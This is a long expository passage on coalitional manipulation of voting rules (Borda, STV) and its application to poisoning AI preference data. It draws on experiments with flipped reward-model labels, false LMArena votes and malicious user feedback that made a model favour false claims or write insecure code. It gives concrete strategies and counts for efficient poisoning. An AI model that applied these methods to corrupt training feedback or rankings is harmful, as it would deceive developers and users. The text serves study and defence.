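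The difficulty of computing a successful lie under Borda with equal votes and many options was unknown until 2011. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger (2011), in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, and Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, independently proved that the problem is NP-complete even with just two liars. Betzler and colleagues showed that this holds even with only three honest ballots.

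Once both liars have put their favourite first, its final score is fixed, and each rival can receive only a limited number of further points before overtaking it. Below first place, each ballot gives out every number of points from zero upwards exactly once. If the rivals' limits add up to exactly the number of points the liars must give out, each rival must receive exactly its limit. The liars then need two orderings of the same numbers that add up, place by place, to a given list. Researchers in scheduling theory had already proved that this problem is NP-complete.

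### The greedy method for a coalition

Two years before those proofs, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009) showed in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem* that such a result would do little to protect Borda. In their method, the liars fill in their ballots one after another. Each puts their preferred candidate first and ranks the rivals in reverse order of their current scores, so that the strongest rival gets no points.

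Davies and colleagues give a small example with four options and two honest ballots, CABD and BCAD. The coalition wants D, which both honest raters rank last.

| Ballots so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest ballots | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| First liar adds DABC | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Second liar adds DABC | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Third liar adds DCBA | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

D wins with three liars. The first liar's ballot leaves A, B and C tied. The second liar can rank those three in any order, and the third ranks them in the reverse order.

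Two liars would have been enough if ties went to the coalition, because the ballots DBAC and DACB leave all four options on 6 points. An outright win takes at least three liars. Two can bring D to 6 points at most, and the three rivals would then share 18, so at least one of them would have 6 or more.

The greedy method can use one more liar than necessary, even when the coalition needs an outright win. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a case with seven options and five honest ballots in which the method needs five liars, although four would be enough. After four greedy ballots, the favourite has 29 points and the five main rivals have 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30. Better planning would have left all five rivals on 28.

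But the method never uses more than one liar beyond the minimum needed. Suppose there are $m$ options, and the method keeps putting a group of strong rivals in the bottom places. It gives the fewest points to whichever of them is ahead, so their consecutive scores differ by at most one point. The highest is therefore at most $(m-2)/2$ points above their average. If these liars could elect the favourite with any set of ballots, the favourite must already be above that average, because no other ballots could give these rivals fewer points in total. One more liar adds $m-1$ points to the favourite and at most $(m-2)/2$ to the average. The favourite is then more than $m/2$ points above the average, which puts it ahead of every rival.

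A coalition that could have succeeded with 25 members thus needs at most 26 with this method, and the calculation takes almost no time. In the 100-rater example, 25 members are enough. C always has fewer points than A, so all 25 liars report BCA under the method.

Davies and colleagues also tried to do without the extra liar. Their methods first decide how many points each rival should get from the whole coalition, then divide those points into valid ballots, which they prove is always possible. They tested these methods on random elections with 4 to 128 options. In the 32,502 cases where they could determine the smallest coalition that would work, the greedy method found it 75% of the time and their best method 99% of the time. These two methods did about as well when the honest ballots tended to resemble each other.

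### How often is a successful lie hard to find?

An NP-completeness proof shows that no method is efficient on every profile, unless P = NP. It doesn't show how common the slow profiles are. The profiles in the Borda proof look very unlike ordinary voting. As Betzler and colleagues point out, the points have to fit exactly for many rivals at once. Their construction also puts the coalition's favourite three-quarters of the way down every honest ballot and adds at least eight filler options for each rival that matters.

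Other researchers have studied how often lies succeed when voters' rankings are random. In 2008, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan considered elections with three options in which every ranking is equally likely. They showed that if the rule treats the options alike and is far from a dictatorship, at least one of the $n$ voters gets a better outcome by replacing their true ranking with a random one, with a probability of at least some constant divided by $n$. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended the result to four or more options, with a smaller lower bound on the probability. Mossel and Miklós Rácz later removed the requirement that the rule treat the options alike.

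These theorems cover nearly every reasonable rule, including those not yet invented. Under any such rule, the chance that a random lie succeeds on a random profile may shrink as the number of voters grows, but no faster than one divided by a fixed power of that number. The chance can still be very low. With $n = 1{,}000$ voters, a bound of order $1/n$ allows for one success in a thousand attempts, or fewer if the constant is small. The theorems also consider only one voter lying at a time and assume that honest opinions are completely random, whereas raters who judge the same chatbot answers often agree.

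Walsh explains why hard cases for coalitions are rare under the veto rule. Random variation spreads out the options' scores among the honest voters. A coalition needs roughly the square root of the number of honest voters to matter, and at that size the scores are seldom so evenly balanced that it has to divide its weight exactly. Walsh's program solved all 10,000 random elections he tested at each setting, with very little searching. He had to construct hard cases deliberately, as in the example with 15 units of rejection against C, where the liars hold 30. Adding a single random honest vote made the problem easy again, if the vote's weight was similar to a liar's.

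STV is a tougher test because computing a successful lie is hard even for one liar. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, improved an earlier search method by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang and measured how long both took. In each round, the liar can only choose whether to save the option that would otherwise be eliminated. If the liar saves it, the ballot stays with that option until it is eliminated, so the liar has no choice to make until then. A search with $m$ options therefore splits into one with $m-1$ and another with at most $m-2$, which limits the growth in work to a factor of about 1.62 per added option.

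The table gives averages for elections with equal numbers of options and voters, run on a desktop computer of the early 2000s.

| Options (and voters) | Earlier method: steps | Earlier method: seconds | Walsh's method: steps | Walsh's method: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 570 | 0.63 | 55 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 14,676 | 33 | 963 | 3 |
| 128 | 8,429,800 | 6,538 | 159,221 | 177 |

With 128 options, the worst-case formula gives more than $10^{26}$ steps, but the program needed about 160,000. When Walsh kept the number of voters fixed, each added option increased the work by only about 0.8%. He got similar results with samples from two sets of real votes, in which scientists ranked trajectories for a NASA spacecraft and a university committee ranked job candidates.

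The table does show, though, that going from 64 to 128 options and voters multiplied the better method's run time by 59, and another doubling or two might make the search impractical. But a single liar has very little chance of changing the result when there are many options and voters. Larger coalitions have a better chance, and Walsh found that the search gets easier as they grow. He tested only coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot, so computing a successful lie under STV could still be hard for a coalition that has to divide its votes.

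### What if the coalition doesn't know the other reports?

All these methods start from a complete list of honest reports, which raters almost never have. Their lack of information may be the best argument for hardness as a defence. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved that uncertainty can make manipulation hard. If a voting rule is hard to manipulate for a coalition with weighted votes that knows how everyone else will vote, then under weak assumptions it is also hard for a single liar with an ordinary vote who is unsure how others will vote.

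*Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2018) studies liars who know only part of each honest ballot. They may know, for instance, that a rater prefers A to B but not where that rater puts C, so the ballot could be ABC, ACB or CAB. The paper distinguishes an optimistic liar, who wants a ballot that works for at least one way of completing the honest ballots, from a cautious liar, who wants one that works for all of them. It also considers an opportunistic liar, who wants a ballot that works in every case where some lie could work.

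Under Borda, the problem is easy for a single liar with full information. When the liar's information has gaps, the problem becomes NP-complete for the optimist and at least comparably hard for the opportunist, even if only a few pairs are missing from each ballot. It stays easy for the cautious liar, who can efficiently find a ballot that is certain to work if one exists. Under plurality, all three versions are easy. Dey and colleagues conclude that computational hardness is still a valid obstacle to manipulation once the model is more realistic.

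However, these are again worst-case proofs, and the paper has no experiments showing how often the hard cases arise. The three aims also don't match what a coalition needs. The optimist's ballot may work only in some unlikely case, while the other two liars need a ballot that succeeds in every case where success is possible. A group of raters would probably settle for a lie that is likely to work. They could look for one by guessing many sets of honest reports, perhaps from published feedback data, and running the greedy method on each.

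In some profiles the coalition needs to know very little. In the 100-rater example, B's supporters only have to be sure that C can't win. Reporting BCA instead of BAC then never hurts them, because it only takes a point from A. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia studied lies of this kind in 2011. Finding them is NP-hard in general for many common rules, but it takes no calculation in this example.

The supporters of B do need more members to make up for what they don't know. With exactly 25 liars, B wins by one point, and the plan fails if a single rater they expected to report BAC reports ABC. If all 38 lie, B leads by 14 points and still wins after a dozen wrong guesses about where the other raters put C.

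### From elections to reward models

None of these theorems covers the fitting of a reward model. Most of the proofs need many options, and the number of possible chatbot answers is enormous. But raters usually compare two answers at a time, which removes the obstacle that makes a successful lie hard to compute under Borda.

The packing puzzle is difficult because each liar has to submit a complete ranking, which awards each number of points exactly once. When raters judge pairs, a liar can choose each pick separately. If the developer samples pairs evenly, the fitted rewards rank the options by total wins, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. The coalition then picks its favourite whenever that option appears, and has to divide the wins in its other comparisons so that no rival's total overtakes the favourite's. This is the same calculation as working out whether a football team can still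 finish top of a league in which only wins count, and standard network-flow methods solve it efficiently. The resulting picks may contradict each other, with A over B, B over C and C over A, but honest raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model sometimes do this too.

A coalition also has less need for an exact solution, because false reports that are too few to change the winner of an election can still shift a reward model. If only 12 of the 25 liars in the example report BCA, A still wins the Borda count by 128 to 116, but its lead over B in fitted reward falls from 0.36 to 0.17, about half the effect of the full coalition. Nobody has to search for this lie, since every extra false report moves the fitted reward in the same direction. Even for ordinary Borda elections, *New Approximation for Borda Coalitional Manipulation* describes an efficient method that brings the strongest rival's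 score close to the lowest the coalition could achieve.

If each of 100 raters independently has a 62% chance of picking A over B, the count for A will typically be about five above or below 62. A coalition can't plan a one-point victory with that much random variation. It also rarely needs such precision, because the profiles that make a successful lie hard to compute require every point to fit, and the same variation makes those profiles unlikely.

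A coalition that wants to change how a chatbot answers questions nobody has rated faces a different problem, because it has to guess how the reward model will generalise from the false reports. The developer may keep its choice of prompts and training method secret, which could protect the result better than any of the hardness proofs. The coalition could still train a small reward model on public feedback data and test its lies on that model first.

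## How many colluding raters does it take to change the result?

The number depends mainly on how close the result would be if everyone were honest. If honest opinion is evenly split, a coalition needs roughly the square root of the number of honest raters, or about 100 among 10,000. If one option has a clear lead, the coalition needs a fixed percentage of the pool, whatever its size. Both estimates assume all the reports concern the same question. But training data covers many topics that few honest raters touch, where a small number of false reports can have a large effect.

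### The square-root law

Suppose $N$ honest raters each choose between A and B as if by independently tossing a fair coin. Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, so that the sum is A's lead. Each choice has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent choices add up, so the lead has a variance of $N$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. One option will typically lead by about 100 votes among 10,000 raters, or 1% of the pool, and by about 1,000 votes among a million, or 0.1%.

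If someone pays $n$ extra raters to vote as a block, the block decides the result whenever the lead among honest raters is smaller than $n$. The bell curve gives the probability that this happens.

| Size of the block | Among 10,000 honest raters | Among 1,000,000 honest raters | Chance that the block decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sqrt{N}$ | 10 | 100 | 8% |
| $0.5\sqrt{N}$ | 50 | 500 | 38% |
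| $\sqrt{N}$ | 100 | 1,000 | 68% |
| $2\sqrt{N}$ | 200 | 2,000 | 95% |
| $3\sqrt{N}$ | 300 | 3,000 | 99.7% |

A pool 100 times larger needs only ten times as many colluders.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, prove a general version for rules that give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, as Borda does. Let $\alpha$ be the number of points for first place. A coalition of $n$ raters can change the gap between two options by at most $\alpha n$ points, so it is powerless if the leader is further ahead than that. The gap among the honest raters is again a sum of independent terms. If each term has a variance of at least $d$, the chance that the gap between a given pair of options is small enough for the coalition to close is at most about

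$$\frac{\alpha n}{\sqrt{dN}}$$

The number of pairs doesn't change as the pool grows, so the coalition's chance of affecting the result falls towards zero if the coalition grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$.

Under Borda with three options, first place earns two points. If all six rankings are equally likely, two of them put A and B two points apart and the other four put them one point apart, so the difference between A's and B's points has a variance of 2 per rater. Across 10,000 honest raters, the gap between A and B is then typically about 141 points, and 71 colluders could close it.

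Procaccia and Rosenschein also consider coalitions that grow faster than $\sqrt{N}$ but remain a tiny share of the pool. The colluders all rank their favourite first and rotate which rival they rank last. If several options tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always elect whichever one it prefers. Its chance of failing shrinks roughly like $e^{-cn^2/N}$ for some constant $c$.

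Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended the law beyond Borda in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*. Their theorem covers every rule that turns each ballot into a list of scores, adds up the lists and uses only the order of the totals. They knew of no common voting rule outside this class. If the coalition grows no faster than $N^p$, with $p$ below one half, the chance that it can manipulate the result is at most of order $N^{p-1/2}$. With $p = 1/4$, for example, this bound is of order 10% for a coalition of 10 among 10,000 raters and 1% for a coalition of 100 among 100 million.

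### Is there a safe number of colluders?

These theorems leave out coalitions close to $\sqrt{N}$ in size. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) finds that the power of a coalition of size $c\sqrt{N}$ rises gradually with $c$, without jumps, as in the table. In a very large pool, the coalition's chance of changing the result is above zero and below one for every positive $c$. A developer therefore can't name a number of colluders at which the danger suddenly begins.

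When $c$ is small, the chance that any coalition of that size could change the winner is at most a constant times $c$. When $c$ is large, a coalition can probably elect any option it likes. Mossel and colleagues give a formula for how large $c$ must be, but it is very conservative. With three options and completely random rankings, it guarantees a 95% chance of success only when $c$ reaches about 464. A coalition that large is possible only in a pool of more than about 215,000 raters. The formula is so conservative partly because it covers every rule that treats raters alike, including very odd ones.

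The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, that every ranking has some chance of occurring, and that every option has a real chance of winning. Earlier experiments by Walsh suggest that the gradual rise doesn't depend on all of these assumptions. According to Mossel and colleagues, he found it for the veto rule and STV, in tests that included correlated votes and votes from real elections. A gradual rise is also typical of problems that computers solve easily, which fits the finding that successful lies are seldom hard to compute.

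Real raters don't all draw their opinions from one distribution. A doctor and a teenager may lean in different directions on the same pair of answers. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, keeps the assumption that raters are independent but lets each have a different distribution, and looks for the combination most favourable to manipulation. For Borda, STV and many other rules, the chance that some coalition of up to $n$ raters could profitably lie is then of order

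$$\min\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{N}},\ 1\right)$$

where $N$ is now the total number of raters. Each additional colluder adds about the same amount to the chance of success until the coalition reaches a size of order $\sqrt{N}$.

This result also settles how often a single rater can gain by lying under Borda or STV when all rankings are equally likely. Earlier theorems guaranteed only that the chance was at least of order $1/N^{67}$, which is negligible even for a small pool. Xia shows that it is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about one in a thousand for a million raters, ignoring a constant factor.

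A coalition has more difficulty electing the option that would otherwise have come last, because it has to overtake every other option. With three options, Xia finds that the chance of success under Borda is on the order of $(n/\sqrt{N})^2$. A coalition one-tenth the size of $\sqrt{N}$ would have a chance on the order of 1% instead of 10%.

Xia's model also allows an adversary to alter a fixed share of the reports before the coalition acts. However small that share is, the worst-case chance of successful manipulation no longer falls as the pool grows, even if the coalition has only one member. The adversary can use the altered reports to turn a fairly close result into a near tie, and any fixed share of $N$ eventually exceeds $\sqrt{N}$. In a pool of 100 million, for example, 0.1% is 100,000 reports, ten times the square root of the pool size.

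### Lopsided and correlated opinion

The square-root law describes near ties, but opinion is often more lopsided. If 55% of honest raters prefer A to B, A's expected lead is a tenth of the pool. Among 10,000 raters that is 1,000 votes, give or take about 100 for chance, so a block of paid raters needs about 1,000 members to overturn it. Among a million raters, it needs about 100,000. In both cases the block must be about a tenth of the pool, and chance variation, which grows with the square root of the pool, has little effect on that share.

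Procaccia and Rosenschein prove this for point-based rules in general. If one option has a higher expected score than all the others, a coalition whose share of the pool shrinks toward zero as the pool grows will almost never stop that option from winning. In the earlier 100-rater example, the coalition needed 25 members to overcome a lead of 24 points. If 10,000 raters held the same three rankings in the same proportions, it would need 2,401.

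The square-root law applies to a large pool only when opinion is almost evenly split. With 10,000 raters, a true split of 50.5 to 49.5 gives the leading option an expected lead of 100 votes, which is as large as the typical effect of chance. With a million raters, the expected lead matches the typical effect of chance at a split of just 50.05 to 49.95. A coalition that cares about one particular question will rarely find opinion so evenly divided, but one willing to influence any of several thousand questions can look for the close ones.

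Correlation between honest raters also widens the typical lead. Suppose the wording or some other feature of each question sways everyone slightly, so that each rater has a 55% chance of picking A on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the rest. Any two raters' answers then have a correlation of only 0.01, but one option leads by about 1,000 votes among 10,000 raters on nearly every question. A block of 200 colluding raters, which would decide 95% of questions if the honest raters were independent, would decide almost none.

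If correlation stays within small groups of raters, such as pairs of friends, the lead still grows like $\sqrt{N}$ and only the constant changes. If the whole pool shares an influence, the result is harder for a coalition to change but easier to change for anyone who controls that influence. For instance, someone who writes the raters' instructions may be able to shift thousands of honest reports without recruiting anyone to lie.

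The size of the pool can also be misleading, because only reports on the same question count towards $N$. If a developer takes the majority of three raters' answers, two colluders control the result of any question they are both assigned. When 10% of a large pool colludes and the developer assigns raters at random, about 3% of questions get at least two colluders. On platforms that let raters choose what to judge, two colluders can control the result of any question they like, however many users the platform has.

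### Community Notes

On X's Community Notes, one such platform, contributors write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate them. X displays a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) measured how many coordinated ratings it would take to get a weaker note displayed.

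At the core of the system is a formula that predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is the user's general leniency and $i_n$ is the note's quality score. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If a note appeals to only one side, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for most of its support and $i_n$ stays low. X displays a note only if its $i_n$ is above about 0.40.

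This makes sheer numbers much less useful to a coalition. It needs accounts whose past ratings place them at different points on the scale, so that their agreement looks like agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes, and the formula placed them between −0.4 and 0.4. They then estimated how few added ratings would push the score of each note less than two weeks old, in data released in January 2025, over the threshold. They worked on a copy of the data rather than the live system.

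| Notes with an initial score below | Fewer than ten ratings enough, positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Fewer than ten ratings enough, positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the level for "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's abstract assumes that colluders can occupy the full range of positions that real users hold. The figure is 7.0% for the positions that the simulated accounts reached. Both figures could be slightly low because the method adds the most effective rating at each step and may miss a smaller combination that would work.

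Notes near the threshold were often easy to push over it even when they already had many ratings, while fewer than ten new ratings were never enough for the notes with the worst scores. As in voting, the margin can matter more than the number of ratings already cast. Unlike in an ordinary vote, a "not helpful" rating can raise $i_n$ if the note's existing raters cluster on one side and like it, and the new rater is even further to that side. The formula in effect fits a line through the ratings and takes the line's height at the centre as the note's quality. A low rating at the far end tilts the line, which raises it at the centre.

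Selvam and colleagues put the cost of ten ratings at $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans to verify ten accounts. That covers beating only the core formula, and X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, recomputes scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. The last would barely hinder a coalition that already has accounts on both sides. The other two become more effective when a coalition uses the same accounts on many notes. A displayed note also attracts new ratings, which may cause X to stop displaying it.

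As a result of the study, X added another check. X asks a sample of contributors to rate a note and computes a separate score from those ratings. If that score differs too much from the overall one, X doesn't display the note as helpful. Colluders can still rate any note, but they can't choose to be in the sample. If X sampled 1% of contributors, a coalition would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to roughly $3,000 per note. This estimate comes from the researchers' cost model, not from a trial. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes for its owner, xAI.

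### Leaderboards of AI models

Public leaderboards are closer to the feedback used in training. On LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by their scores. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added as many as 10,000 false votes to a set of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models, each time trying to raise a particular model's rank.

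The most effective false-voting method tested lifted models by up to 20 places. Twenty-three of the 55 models rose by more than ten places, and eight could reach the top five. A much simpler method is to vote for the chosen model whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. This lifted models by up to 15 places and brought 15 into the top five. For many models, a gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. The paper's highest figure, a rise of 45 places, comes from adding copies of other models to the leaderboard and choosing prompts that suit the favoured one, not from false votes.

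Many of the votes that helped the favoured model were on pairs that didn't include it. Voting this way is the same lie as in the 100-rater example, and it works here because the Bradley–Terry fit behaves much like the Borda count.

How far a model rose depended strongly on how many others scored just above it. A model just below a group with similar scores could pass several of them with a small increase in its own score, while models in second to fourth place were hard to move. Changes in rank can therefore exaggerate the effect of false votes, since a jump of ten places may reflect a small change in the fitted scores.

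Fleisig and colleagues also repeated the experiment with datasets of different sizes and found that the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total, as expected in the lopsided case. Real models differ in strength, so the gaps between their win rates don't close as votes accumulate, and the coalition needs a fixed share of the votes rather than a number that grows with the square root of the total. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, and 2% of five million is 100,000. Changing a larger leaderboard takes more false votes, but one person can cast many, so 100,000 false votes could come from fewer than 100,000 colluders.

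In their experiments, Fleisig and colleagues mostly assume that voters know which models they are judging, although LMArena hides the names. In a separate test, they identified open-weight models correctly more than 80% of the time but did much worse with models available only through a company's interface. They didn't try to change any model's ranking on the live site, where LMArena's defences against automated voting might have stopped them.

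### False labels in a reward model's training data

A leaderboard has a few dozen or a few hundred options, and many people judge each one. A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged, so the effect of false reports depends on what the model learns from them. In an early experiment, *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that reversing selected rankings could make a chatbot's answers longer without weakening its safety training. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how the damage grows with the share of false labels.

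Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and two billion parameters, on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers, after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the comparisons, from none to half. Wu tracked the reward margin (the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers) and the pairwise accuracy (how often the preferred answer scores higher).

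Wu halved the smaller model's reward margin by swapping 16.3% of the labels, and the larger model's by swapping 32.6%. Accuracy changed much less. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% swapped. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss a large loss of signal.

The divergence between the two measures follows from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. If someone swaps one label in six at random, A's share falls to about 77% and the gap to about 1.2. But A still has the higher reward, so the model predicts the majority's choice. Given enough data, random swaps reverse a majority only if they affect more than half of the labels.

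The loss of margin matters once the developer uses the rewards to choose between outputs. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the damaged reward models pick the best answer to each. As the share of swapped labels rose, the benefit of choosing from many answers shrank, and it disappeared when half of the labels were swapped. The damaged models still gave their selected answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

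These percentages don't measure how many colluders it takes to change the result, because colluders wouldn't swap labels at random. In the 100-rater example, the coalition put B ahead of A by changing 25 of the 300 picks (about 8%), while random errors in 10% of the picks would have left A ahead.

In a further experiment by Wu, the effect of swapping labels depended heavily on the choice of labels. Swapping the 30% of comparisons with the widest reward margins reversed the smaller model's preference on 23% of pairs, while swapping the 30% with the narrowest margins reversed it on 40%. Swapping half of all the labels at random reversed it on only slightly more (44%). Honest raters also disagree most on close comparisons, so a false report there is less likely to stand out.

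### Feedback from ordinary users

Some developers also train on feedback that users give while chatting with a model. They often assume that the volume of honest feedback will outweigh the feedback from a few malicious users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested this assumption on a seven-billion-parameter model.

In one test, 10% of 2,000 feedback reports were false and favoured a claim about an imaginary animal. The model chose the false claim in 5% of two-choice questions before training and in 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the test. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so an ordinary check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

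In another test, on invented financial news, 100 false reports among 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1% of the data, raised the share of the time the model chose the false answer from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues found that the effect depended mainly on the number of false reports, and much less on the number of ordinary ones.

That seems to contradict the leaderboard experiments, where a larger dataset required proportionally more false votes. The difference is probably in what the honest reports were about. Every honest vote on a leaderboard helps determine the same ranking, while ordinary feedback about cooking or homework does little to correct a claim about the stock market, so adding more of it doesn't protect the model. In terms of the square-root law, $N$ was close to zero for the questions under attack, although the dataset contained thousands of reports.

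The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 reports, 40% of them false, it went back to its original answers about the imaginary animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 reports, half of them false, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Computer code was an exception. After training on 2,000 reports, 10% of them false, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

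The training method also mattered. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. With DPO, the false reports affected only about 11% of two-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The models were small by current standards, and commercial developers may filter their feedback in ways that outsiders can't test.

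### Has this happened in paid annotation work?

The researchers in these experiments created all the false reports themselves, by simulating accounts, adding votes or swapping labels. None of the experiments documents a real group of paid raters who agreed to lie about their preferences. They show how much damage a given number of false reports can do, but not how often raters collude.

The closest documented case comes from politics. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, uses the Borda count for some elections, and the political scientist Benjamin Reilly reported in 2002 that people there voted strategically and that it worked. Fleisig and colleagues cite his work as evidence that people exploit the rule's weaknesses when they care about the result. But politicians know one another and have a lot at stake, which may not be true of raters who work alone for a contractor.

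False preference labels have also entered training data by accident. Wu describes a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used feedback dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the error only when they inspected the data by hand, months after its release.

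## Can lying be told from honest disagreement when only totals are visible?

Totals alone can't show that anyone lied, because honest raters who held the reported views would have produced the same totals. Collecting more totals doesn't help. An auditor also has to know something about honest raters, such as what they usually report or how they choose. An auditor who is wrong about this may miss a coalition or accuse an honest minority.

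### Several explanations for the same totals

Let $\theta_r$ be the share of raters whose true ranking is $r$, and let $m(s \mid r)$ be the share of those raters who report the ranking $s$. The share of all reports that show $s$ is then

$$q_s = \sum_r \theta_r\, m(s \mid r)$$

An auditor can estimate $q$ from the totals, but $\theta$ and $m$ are both unknown. If everyone is honest, $m(s \mid r)$ is 1 when $s$ and $r$ are the same ranking and 0 otherwise, so $q$ equals $\theta$. Any $q$ is therefore consistent with nobody having lied and $\theta = q$. A fact is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would establish it. Lying isn't identifiable from totals, because even with enough raters to know $q$ almost exactly, the auditor still couldn't tell whether anyone had lied.

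In the example with 100 raters, the totals after the lie are 40 ABC, 13 BAC, 25 BCA and 22 CAB. At least three different scenarios would produce these totals.

| What happened | True ABC | True BAC | True BCA | True CAB | Borda result if all had been honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody lied | 40 | 13 | 25 | 22 | B wins by 1 point |
| 25 supporters of B ranked A last | 40 | 38 | 0 | 22 | A wins by 24 points |
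| 25 supporters of A took a bribe to report BCA | 65 | 13 | 0 | 22 | A wins by 74 points |

So the auditor can't tell whether B is the rightful winner or should have lost by a wide margin.

Pair counts give even less information. The manipulated counts (62–38 for A against B, 78–22 for B against C and 53–47 for A against C) are compatible with any number of BCA reports from 25 to 38. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that finding how many people hold each ranking requires rankings of at least three options.

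The vote count for a single pair is ambiguous even when everyone is honest. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split reflects lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both. A count of 62–38 could come from 62 firm supporters of A and 38 of B, or from 24 supporters of A and 76 people who don't care, half of whom happened to pick A.

### Why no test can beat guessing

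A test's false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags honest data, and its power is the chance that it flags manipulated data. How far apart the two can be depends on the total variation distance between the honest distribution $P$ and the manipulated distribution $Q$. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|$$

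"The test flags the data" is one such event. Its probability under $Q$ can't exceed its probability under $P$ by more than this distance, so a test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ obeys

$$\text{power} \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Suppose the auditor knows that the honest shares are 40% ABC, 38% BAC and 22% CAB, and sees one report drawn at random. The coalition has changed 25% of all reports from BAC to BCA, so the total variation distance between the honest and observed distributions is 0.25. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then detects the misreporting at most 30% of the time. With ten independent draws, the distance rises to 0.94, because there is a 94% chance that at least one report is BCA, which no honest rater would have submitted.

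A smaller coalition is harder to detect. If it alters a share $\varepsilon$ of the reports, the distance between the honest and altered distributions after $n$ independent draws is at most $n\varepsilon$. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026), a paper on comparing shapes in data, uses this bound to show that no fixed amount of data is enough to detect every possible alteration.

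These figures assume that the auditor knows the honest distribution. If several distributions could be honest, the false-alarm rate has to hold for all of them, including the one closest to the manipulated data. If any distribution could be honest, the manipulated one could be too, so the distance to the closest honest distribution is zero and no test has power above $\alpha$. An auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can then do no better than flag one dataset in twenty at random.

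Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, trace this kind of result to Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage, who showed in 1956 that no useful test can determine whether a population's mean is zero if the population may have any distribution with a mean. Bertanha and Moreira also show that no test has power above its false-alarm rate if and only if mixtures of honest distributions come arbitrarily close to every dishonest one. They recommend restricting the set of possible distributions or testing a narrower claim.

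Mixtures of dishonest strategies also matter, because an auditor may not know what the coalition wants. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) contains an example that is easily adapted to raters. Suppose that when raters are honest, the share of reports favoring A is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A coalition for A makes that share equally likely to be anywhere above 50%, and a coalition for B makes it equally likely to be anywhere below 50%. Each coalition is at a distance of 0.5 from honesty, but an even mixture of the two is indistinguishable from honest data. A test that flags shares above 95% has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 10% of the coalitions for A and none of those for B, so it catches 5% of the even mixture, which is no better than guessing.

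### Assumptions that restore some information

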